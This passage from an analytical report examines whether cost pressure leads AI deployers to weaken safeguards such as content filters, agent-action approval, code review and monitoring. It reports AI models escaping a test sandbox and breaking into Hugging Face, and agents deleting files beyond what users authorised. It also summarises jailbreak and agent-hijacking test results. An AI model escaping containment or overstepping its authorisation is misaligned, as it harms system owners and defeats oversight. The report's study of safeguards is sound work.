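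Download counts are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Someone who wanted to save money would choose a compressed copy. Almost half the repositories had a compression label, but these accounted for only about a tenth of the downloads. The survey relied on labels and did not inspect the files, and some users may compress the model themselves after downloading it.

The reasons people give for removing refusal training, or for using models without it, have little to do with cost. NPR found several X users who said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, a member of a crime forum who wanted help with scam calls, and an Islamic State supporter who claimed to have researched an attack. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops an abliteration tool, objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, which he thinks stifles intellectual life. These are anecdotes, and people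 with ordinary business reasons are less likely to post about them or interest a reporter. Still, demand for forbidden content, dislike of being refused, and curiosity seem to explain most of the visible cases.

A few businesses do have a financial reason to remove refusals. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in catching criminals. A firm that tests its clients' defences could lower its cost per task by removing refusals, but it could often get the same benefit by renting a model that refuses less, without hosting anything. Editing a model makes commercial sense mainly when no rented model will do the work, or when the data is too sensitive to send to a provider.

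## What deployers switch off, and why

If deployers considered only running costs, they would probably cut human review first, then flat-fee filters on cheap models, and refusal training last. Human review has shrunk among users of a popular programming agent and at a software company that opened its records to researchers. But the documented reasons have more to do with interruptions, delays and overworked reviewers than with cost, and automated checks have usually taken over part of the work. There is much less evidence about filters. Monitoring has grown, at least at OpenAI.

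### Content filters

Microsoft's Azure cloud, which sells access to OpenAI's models, turns content filters on by default. *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* describes the rules as of late 2024. Classifiers check prompts and answers for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and rate the severity of what they find as safe, low, medium or high. The default setting blocks medium and high. Any customer can change the threshold, separately for prompts and answers, so a crime-fiction site could block only the most severe violence.

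Turning these filters off, even partly, requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft wasn't accepting new ones at the time. Customers had more control over the optional filters, such as those for jailbreaks and copyrighted text, but they could lose Microsoft's copyright protection if they switched some of them off.

Approved customers can also choose an "annotate only" setting, in which the classifiers still run and label the text but block nothing. This saves no computing, so a customer who wants it presumably objects to blocked requests rather than the cost of filtering. The guide mentions no discount for loosening or removing a filter.

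In *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, Rehman (2025) complained that the default filters sometimes blocked or altered phone numbers that his company's chatbots handled. Emails then arrived without the conversation transcript, and text messages went out with wrong values. A Microsoft moderator suggested a custom filter with looser thresholds and, if that failed, applying for modified filtering. The moderator also confirmed that most customers still couldn't switch off the default filter. This is only one customer, but his problem was legitimate work lost to the filter (*b* · *v* in the keep-or-remove rule), and the running cost (*c*) didn't come up.

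Amazon Bedrock lets customers choose whether to use its safety filters, and which ones. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer builds a "guardrail" from one or more filters and applies it by referring to it when calling the model. Dropping one filter saves its fee but may not save any time, because AWS runs the input filters in parallel and the customer still waits for the slowest.

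A Bedrock filter can also save money, because when it blocks a customer's message, AWS charges for the check but not for the model. In the earlier support example, checking the input costs $0.0006 and running GPT-5.6 Sol costs $0.022, so the check would pay for itself if it blocked about one message in 37. Few shops receive that many harmful messages, but one that attracts spammers or pranksters might. On Gemma 3 4B the check could never pay for itself, because it costs more than the model.

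The two guides show that customers can loosen or drop filters, but not how many do. Because Azure's standard filters are on by default, a customer without them must have asked for their removal, whereas a Bedrock customer without a guardrail may never have considered adding one.

### Approving an agent's actions

There is far more data about human approval, mostly from Anthropic. Its programming agent, Claude Code, can run commands and change files on a developer's computer. By default it used to ask permission each time, which made almost every action an oversight hook. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%. The same users rejected 39%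 of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a job, so they were still exercising some judgement.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped looking, because most commands are harmless. But many users had already removed the approval step themselves. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips every request. (The setting that turns this mode on has the word "dangerously" in its name.)

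Users seem to switch off approval requests because they interrupt work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a developer can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps stopping for approval. The interruptions also cost money. A developer who spends ten seconds on each of 100 requests a day loses about 17 minutes, worth about $8 at the $30 an hour assumed earlier. The larger loss may be the time the agent sits idle until the developer comes back.

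People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's own study, reposted by The Greek Courier. Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong.

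The Decoder was more sceptical, on the grounds that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interruption is also a weaker control than approval, because it works only if someone is watching, and the agent may have deleted a file before that person reacts. Part of the trend may not be about trust. The Greek Courier notes that Claude Code asked about everything by default, and that some users may have been adjusting the product to their taste.

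In Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces step-by-step approval, a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, while companies on enterprise plans still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps on individual and team plans.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without a check. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to a classifier, a language model that sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve an action. The classifier's first stage gives a one-word verdict and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about it at length before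 deciding, as in the similar cascade Anthropic built for its content classifiers.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

("Overeager" actions are those in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by deleting shared files when asked to tidy up. There were only 52 of them in the test, so the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%.)

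Anthropic added the second stage because the first alone blocked about one harmless action in twelve, even though the second stage uses more computing and lets more dangerous actions through. Competition on token prices would have pushed towards keeping only the cheaper first stage.

Whether auto mode made users less safe depends on how carefully they had been checking. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. To test typical behavior, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replaced the command in one permission request with a plainly dangerous one. Anthropic reports that the testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

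The classifier blocked 937 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped six that the classifier allowed, so the total would have been 943 if Anthropic had kept human approvals on top of the classifier. On these figures, a firm with the classifier in place could drop the human step with little loss.

But the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers who look after a live customer database may well do better. Anthropic, which sells the product and ran the study, also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison wasn't randomised, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests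 for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it.

Anthropic also had an outside company, the British AI safety firm Apollo Research, test the system by planting synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did this work before it made auto mode the default, which suggests it wanted a working replacement and not just an excuse to drop oversight.

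Both readings of the trend are right about some users. The developers who skipped every request had dropped approval without replacing it. Switching to auto mode reduced protection for those who had reviewed requests carefully, but probably increased it for those who had clicked "yes" to everything. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because approval fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. The classifier has since blocked something in about 10% of the company's sessions.

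Money does play a part. Anthropic advertises that, among its team and enterprise customers, auto-mode users produce about 25% more finished code changes, though users who choose auto mode may be more productive to begin with. The classifier uses extra tokens, but Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for them when it announced the new default. Subscribers therefore have one less financial reason to turn the check off, and Anthropic bears the cost.

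### Reviewing what the AI has written

Software companies usually have a second check after the approval of an agent's actions during its work. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before the company merges it into the product. This review catches ordinary bugs as well as security holes, so it protects quality at least as much as safety.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

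Developers started using AI at different times, which let the researchers compare each one's output before and after. Their basic model is

log(*y*) = *α* + *β*₁ · *A* + *β*₂ · *M* + error

where *y* is a developer's pull requests in a given month, *α* is that developer's own usual level, *A* is 1 in months when the developer used AI, and *M* is 1 after the target was announced. The logarithm turns the coefficients into multipliers, so a coefficient of 0.38 means output 1.46 times as high. A stricter version replaces *M* with a separate level for each month, so that anything affecting the whole company in that month drops out.

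Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. In the stricter model, which adds a term for accumulated AI use, AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase. The researchers are more confident of the direction than the size, because developers chose when and how much to use AI. They found little sign that people had gamed the target. The typical pull request got longer, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

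The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
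| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The total amount of human review increased, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that reached the product without human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of rejected or abandoned work grew by two-thirds. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature, which suggests the extra activity wasn't mostly repair. None of these measures would detect a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that becomes hard to maintain.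 A company that has just reduced review may also notice fewer of its mistakes.

Judging by the records, delay was the main pressure. After adjusting for length, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than the same developer's other work. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, at least 114 hours at the worst point, and at least 73 hours in 2026. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Overall waiting times then fell because fewer changes went through the slower human review, which never returned to its earlier speed.

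The company had money to spend on AI. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request by the end. That would pay for around twelve minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, but companies can't hire reviewers by the minute, because a useful reviewer has to know the code. A company can't double the number of such people in ten months.

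This case comes close to showing safety being cut first. The company reduced the share of work that people checked while it could still have saved money elsewhere, for instance by limiting the use of AI tools. But it was trying to meet an output target, not save money, and human review slowed developers down. Management counted every merged change equally towards the target, whether or not anyone had read it. Pressure on price could have a similar effect, since producing more with the same staff lowers the cost of each change, but this case doesn't show that it did.

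Human review became rarer for all the company's pull requests, not just the AI-written ones. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review.

One company with unlimited AI budgets may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, about the same share as in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. But weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

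Review rates were lowest among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These contributors already worked with less review than others, and the spread of agents then reduced it further, so the later figure alone would overstate the effect of AI.

In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers also indicated that they adopted AI review because the number of pull requests was growing. In the accompanying survey, 79% used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. Still, 89% said they checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. But checking a comment is less work than reading the code from scratch, and a reviewer who starts from the AI's comments may never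 look at the parts it didn't mention.

### Gaps in monitoring

Monitoring is the one feature that has clearly expanded, but a gap can still arise without anyone removing anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their ability to exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran without the protections it gives customers. The classifiers that block dangerous computer-security requests were off because they would have stopped the behaviour being tested. OpenAI also monitored its models' written reasoning, but had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research.

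In its plan for improvements, OpenAI doesn't give cost as the reason for either gap. Some of the missing protections would have been very cheap. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave the models the standard instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. The instructions add only a few tokens to each run, so cost can't explain why the tests ran without them. OpenAI presumably hadn't expected to need them in an environment it believed was sealed off.

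Monitoring written reasoning, by contrast, is expensive. After the incident, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model has access to tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the expanded system uses about 20% as much computing as the workloads it monitors, which adds $200,000 to each $1 million of computing. So OpenAI had been saving a considerable amount by leaving research unmonitored, whatever its reason. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

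The 20% is far more than the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for its content classifiers, even though OpenAI also uses checks that take little compute to decide where to look more closely. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes first scan a model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the full record before alerting a person. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through this system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

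More monitoring wouldn't necessarily have been enough, because a deployer that pays for monitoring gets little protection if it doesn't follow up on the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to a problem on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 5 July its staff opened a security investigation after a server that the models had been misusing went down. They rebuilt the server the next day, and by 8 July the models were using it to reach the internet again.

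OpenAI's most serious alarms now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Some of these pauses will turn out to be unnecessary, so monitoring now also delays work. In September a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. The new system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

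OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new urgency to the July incident and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at computer attacks. That serious failure and the more capable model made OpenAI willing to accept a cost it had avoided, or perhaps never considered.

OpenAI's customer products had safeguards that its own research lacked. This suggests that price competition did not cause the earlier gap, because it should have weakened protection most in the products that compete on price. Pressure to develop models quickly could still have contributed, since tests are easier to run without filters and alarms, but the technical report attributes the missing filters to the purpose of the test.

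## Whether buyers choose models by cost per task

Price competition can weaken safety features only if buyers respond to price, and it favours models with weaker safeguards only if those models also cost less per finished task. There is some evidence on both points. Marketplaces for AI models publish some of what their customers buy, and a US government centre has compared Chinese and American models on price and safeguards.

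### How usage responds to price

The largest study of usage comes from the model marketplace OpenRouter. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from the year to November 2025. They could see which model each customer used and what it cost, but not what anyone wrote. Across models, a 10% lower price went with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more usage.

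Some of their examples show why this figure is a poor guide to how buyers choose. Usage here is relative to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Price paid per million tokens | Relative usage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.15 | 65% |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | $0.39 | 48% |
| GPT-5 Pro | $34.97 | 0.04% |
| Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | 0.01% |

Qwen 2 7B costs about a fortieth as much as Claude and has about one nine-thousandth of the usage, presumably because it can't do most of the work people give Claude. Better models usually cost more, so comparing usage across models mixes the effect of price with the effect of quality. Such a comparison almost certainly understates how much price matters to a shop choosing between two models that could both do its support work.

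Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoided much of this problem by comparing the same model at different hosting companies. More than 20 companies may host a popular open-weight model, and their prices change from day to day. The economists estimated the price elasticity, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%, at just above one. A host that cut its price by 10% would therefore gain a little over 10% in usage. They call the estimate preliminary, since hosts may change prices because demand has changed. (Three of the four work at least partly for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to models.)

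If the elasticity is near one, a host gains little from cutting its price. Suppose it makes $20 profit on every $100 of sales, and dropping a safeguard would save $5. In the short run, its profit would rise by $5 if it kept its price the same, but only by about $1 if it cut the price by 5% and sold about 5% more. If it kept its price the same, customers comparing prices would see no sign that the safeguard was gone.

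Developers' prices can have a much larger effect. In July 2026 OpenAI cut its list prices by about 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and left the price of GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to greater efficiency. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that customers had lately seemed much more interested in price, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

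According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, its customers' daily usage of Luna rose 13.8-fold and their usage of Terra rose 5.6-fold during a discount period from 27 July to 14 August. Usage of Sol rose only 1.1-fold, so the general growth of AI explains little of the increase. Most of the share that OpenAI gained came from other developers. These figures don't give a reliable estimate of price elasticity, because Terra and Luna were new and the discounts overlapped with the list-price cuts. Usage stayed high after the discounts ended, though OpenRouter attributes this mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers.

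This is the best evidence that buyers will leave a developer over price. It doesn't show that they will switch to a model with weaker safeguards, because OpenAI gained the customers. If OpenAI took some of that business from the Chinese open-weight models, price competition moved work to models with stronger safeguards.

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical buyers. They chose a service that makes it easy to change models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a company with a yearly contract. But some of the most cost-conscious businesses run open-weight models on their own hardware and don't appear in the data. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They work for OpenRouter, which earns a percentage of what customers spend, and for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they have an interest in concluding that customers will pay for quality.

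Demirer and colleagues, who also had data on companies using Microsoft's Azure, found that more than half of firms use only one model in a given month, and that most of the others send over 90% of their work to one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month. These findings count against Leike's expectation that customers would abandon a model over a 10% loss in performance.

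But firms do switch when a better model comes out. The top model on OpenRouter usually leads for only a few months. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a later article by three of the same economists, which found that firms were using price falls to move to more capable models. The median score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. A business that spends its savings on better models isn't looking for the lowest possible cost, and has less reason to economise on filters.

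### Bulk work and demanding work

Price and usage vary widely by kind of work. Aubakirova and colleagues found that customers paid more than the median price of $0.73 per million tokens for help with finance, health and marketing, and used it relatively little. Translation was cheap and fairly low in volume. Programming and roleplay, the two largest uses, were priced at or below the median.

Programming's middling price is a little misleading, because programming agents send the same text repeatedly and providers charge much less for text they have already processed. In Demirer and colleagues' data, programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, while people who wanted roleplay or translation used much less capable ones. A failed program can waste an hour of an engineer's time, which costs far more than the tokens. For a routine translation, several models may be good enough,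 and buyers can then choose by price.

Open-weight models do best in cheap, high-volume work, but price may not be the main reason. Over half of their usage on OpenRouter was for roleplay and storytelling, where refusals can be a nuisance. Some of those users may have chosen an open-weight model because it would write the scene they wanted, and would have chosen it even if it had cost as much as a closed model. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of how a shop would choose a model to handle refunds.

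Prices have also fallen fastest for the cheapest models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. Flagship prices show almost no trend, because the newest flagship models carry a large premium for reasoning. Unless filter fees fall as fast, businesses using the cheapest models will spend a growing share of their bill on filters.

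### Why cheaper tokens may not mean cheaper tasks

A buyer who compares cost per task has to estimate how many tokens each model will use and how often it will fail. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to measure the price of AI services both per token and per completed task, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores.

How fast prices per token have fallen depends on how they are measured. An index that follows each model's own price fell about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. An index that estimates the price of a fixed level of capability fell about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). All of this second fall came from new models that were more capable than their predecessors and sold at similar prices, so the many firms that stay with one model would have seen hardly any of it.

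Even the 40% fall in price per token may not make tasks cheaper, because it is cancelled out if the newer model writes 67% more tokens to finish the same job. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. One of the resulting series rises by about 36% a year, another more than doubles, and a third falls by about 38%. Each trend is so uncertain that it could be either a rise or a fall, and Zhu has withdrawn an earlier per-task result for that reason.

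The main weakness is that the token counts all date from July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. The series are also short. Two months account for half of the fall in the per-token index, and it didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. The prices are list prices, so they don't include private discounts.

Zhu also cites a much larger estimate from the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu can't test this estimate because the data include only 14 of the 87 models behind it. Epoch's figure tracks the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, whichever model provides it. A business would get the full saving only by switching every time a cheaper option appeared, and most firms switch much less often.

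### Chinese and American models on price and safeguards

The most direct comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises tests from September 2025, in which CAISI compared three open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

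Some of the tests measured resistance to jailbreaks, and others measured agent hijacking. CAISI defines agent hijacking as hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make it do something harmful. For example, instructions hidden in a customer's attachment might make a shop's support agent send the attacker other customers' details.

DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as those built on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

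DeepSeek V3.1, the less guarded model, wasn't cheaper either. One of the American models cost 35% less on average to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks. The security news site iHLS identifies it as GPT-5-mini. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports jailbreak compliance rates of 5% to 12% across the American models, so GPT-5-mini was presumably both cheap and well guarded. A buyer who compared cost per task would have had no reason to accept DeepSeek's weaker safeguards.

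Seven months later the price advantage had mostly reversed. CAISI (2026) compared the full cost of each task that both DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini solved. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model similar to DeepSeek in both ability and price per token. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Neither model has the lower price for every type of token, so the table shows what the shop would pay each for the earlier support request. It uses the same list prices as CAISI and assumes that both models use the same number of tokens.

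| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, new input / stored input / output | $1.74 / $0.0145 / $3.48 | $0.75 / $0.075 / $4.50 |
| Request with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens | $0.0035 | $0.0030 |
| The same with 2,000 tokens of reasoning | $0.0104 | $0.0120 |
| The same with 20,000 tokens of stored input as well | $0.0107 | $0.0135 |

"Stored input" is text the provider has already processed, such as the shop's returns policy. GPT-5.4 mini is 14% cheaper for the short request, but DeepSeek is 13% cheaper once the models reason at length, and 21% cheaper with the stored text. The shop can't tell which model is cheaper from the price list alone. CAISI's comparison also leaves out the cost of failed attempts, though the two models' success rates were similar on most of the tests.

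The V4 evaluation covers ability and cost but not safeguards, so it doesn't show what a buyer would give up for the lower price. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains a hijacking attempt, 1% of those attempts succeed against GPT-5.4 mini, and V4 Pro is 12 times as vulnerable, as R1-0528 was. The shop would then suffer 11 extra incidents per million tasks. On the request with reasoning, DeepSeek would save it about $1,560 per million tasks, which would be worthwhile only if an incident cost the shop less than about $140, and a leaked customer list would usually cost more.

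### Safeguards in later Chinese models

Later Chinese models haven't all been as weak as DeepSeek's. In the hijacking test described in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model works in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and the testers plant attacks in each. They tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the most effective for each model and situation, and tested it on new cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against a program that kept generating new attacks, though not as long as the closed American models.

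Its refusals were less consistent. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks, with and without public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked for a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a more capable Chinese model, also didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks.

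GLM-5.2's results partly fit the idea that buyers pay for safety when they would bear the loss themselves. The model does well against hijacking, which hurts the business that deploys the agent, but is more permissive about exploits and dangerous biology, which mostly hurt other people. However, its refusals of openly malicious requests also protect other people, and one model is too few to establish a pattern. Its developer, Z.ai, published no results on agent security or safeguards, so it doesn't seem to have been using either to win customers.

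### What the government tests leave open

CAISI is in an awkward position to judge this market because the Trump administration directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first results as proof that American AI "dominates". But CAISI itself called the results preliminary and said they weren't an endorsement of any model, according to the government technology site MeriTalk.

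The choice of setup affects the safeguard results. In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran the Chinese models' weights on its own servers but used the American models as customers get them, with the developers' filters on. This is a fair comparison for a business that would host the Chinese model itself and add no filters. It may overstate the difference for a business that rents the model from a host that adds filters. It also understates the danger from people who want to misuse an open-weight model, because they can remove its refusals altogether.

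Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, criticise how CAISI measured ability in the V4 evaluation. Three of the nine benchmarks account for the gap it found between DeepSeek and the best American models. One of the three is private, CAISI scored another differently from the public ranking, and it tested DeepSeek on only part of the third and estimated the rest. Epoch's index puts the gap at three to seven months, compared with CAISI's eight. Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI gave the models simple tools instead of the software they were trained to work in. Better tools could change how many tokens each model uses and how often it succeeds, and therefore the cost comparison. These criticisms don't challenge the findings about jailbreaks and hijacking.

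If less guarded models are cheaper, weak safeguards are probably not the reason. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Refusal training adds nothing to the cost per token, and a filter at Amazon's price adds only a few per cent to the cost of an expensive model. Most of the difference must have other causes, such as competition between hosts that pay nothing for the weights. But the selection formula applies whatever makes one kind of deployment grow faster, so weak safeguards can still spread if the cheapest models happen to have them.

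So far, buyers have chosen models by cost per task only to a limited extent. Aubakirova and colleagues report that Chinese open-weight models went from 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, averaging 13% over the year, and that all open-weight models made up about a third of usage by late 2025. Demirer and colleagues, using data from OpenRouter's public pages, report that the share for all open-weight models stayed below 30% and fell after August. In both studies, most tokens still went to models that cost far more.

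### Whether buyers pay for safety

Buyers who pay ten times as much for a model with the same intelligence score must be getting something else for their money, or believe they are. Demirer and colleagues conclude only that open and closed models differ in ways that intelligence scores don't capture. Safety could be one of those differences, but so could speed, reliability, technical support, worries about sending data to an unfamiliar company, or the trouble of switching. Aubakirova and colleagues mention trust as a reason for paying more, but they didn't ask customers what they meant by it.

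The premium therefore sets only a generous upper limit on what these buyers pay for safety. A procurement rule that requires certain safeguards would show that an organisation wants them, but not how much more it would pay. To measure that, someone would have to offer buyers the same model with and without a safeguard and vary the price difference. Amazon did something close to this when it cut the price of its content filter. Its records should show how many customers bought the filter before and after the cut, and whether businesses on the cheapest models were the least likely to pay for it.

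## When competition reduces safety and when it raises it

A shop choosing an AI supplier can quickly compare prices and test answers, but it can't easily find out whether a supplier's filter is on or whether anyone checks a refund before the money goes out. Economists call this hidden quality. Even buyers who would gladly pay for safety can't reward it, because they can't tell careful sellers from careless ones. If most of the harm from a missing safeguard also falls on people other than the buyer, a seller who removes it loses no customers and can charge less.

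In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a related difficulty, now called the multitask problem. When an employee has two duties that compete for time and the employer can measure only one, a bonus for that one draws effort away from the other. A school that pays teachers by test results may get less of everything the tests leave out, and might do better to pay a flat salary. Much the same happened at the software company that set a target for merged pull requests, where engineers produced far more code and people reviewed a smaller share of it.

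Price competition rewards low cost, much as a strong bonus would, but it doesn't necessarily harm safety. When two tasks support each other, rewarding one also encourages the other. The effect on safety therefore depends a lot on whether a safety feature helps deliver what buyers pay for or gets in the way of it.

### Two firms and one check

Two hypothetical companies, Quick and Careful, process refunds for online retailers. Each spends $1.00 per refund on everything except safety. Careful also runs a check that costs five cents per refund and prevents a type of incident that would otherwise happen once in 10,000 refunds and do $1,000 of damage. The check prevents an average of ten cents of damage per refund, so it is worth having when everyone's gains and losses are counted.

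Quick's costs depend on how much of the $1,000 it has to pay itself, which is the borne loss.

| Borne loss per incident | Quick's cost per refund | Careful's cost per refund | Cheaper firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.00 | $1.05 | Quick |
| $200 | $1.02 | $1.05 | Quick |
| $500 | $1.05 | $1.05 | Neither |
| $800 | $1.08 | $1.05 | Careful |

The result flips when a company bears $500 per incident, which is the cost of the check divided by the chance of an incident. A company without competitors has the same threshold but can ignore it more easily. If it charges $1.50 and bears $200 per incident, it earns 45 cents per refund with the check and 48 cents without. A cautious owner can afford the three cents. Once Quick offers refunds at $1.04, Careful must match that price and lose a cent on every refund, or give up its customers.

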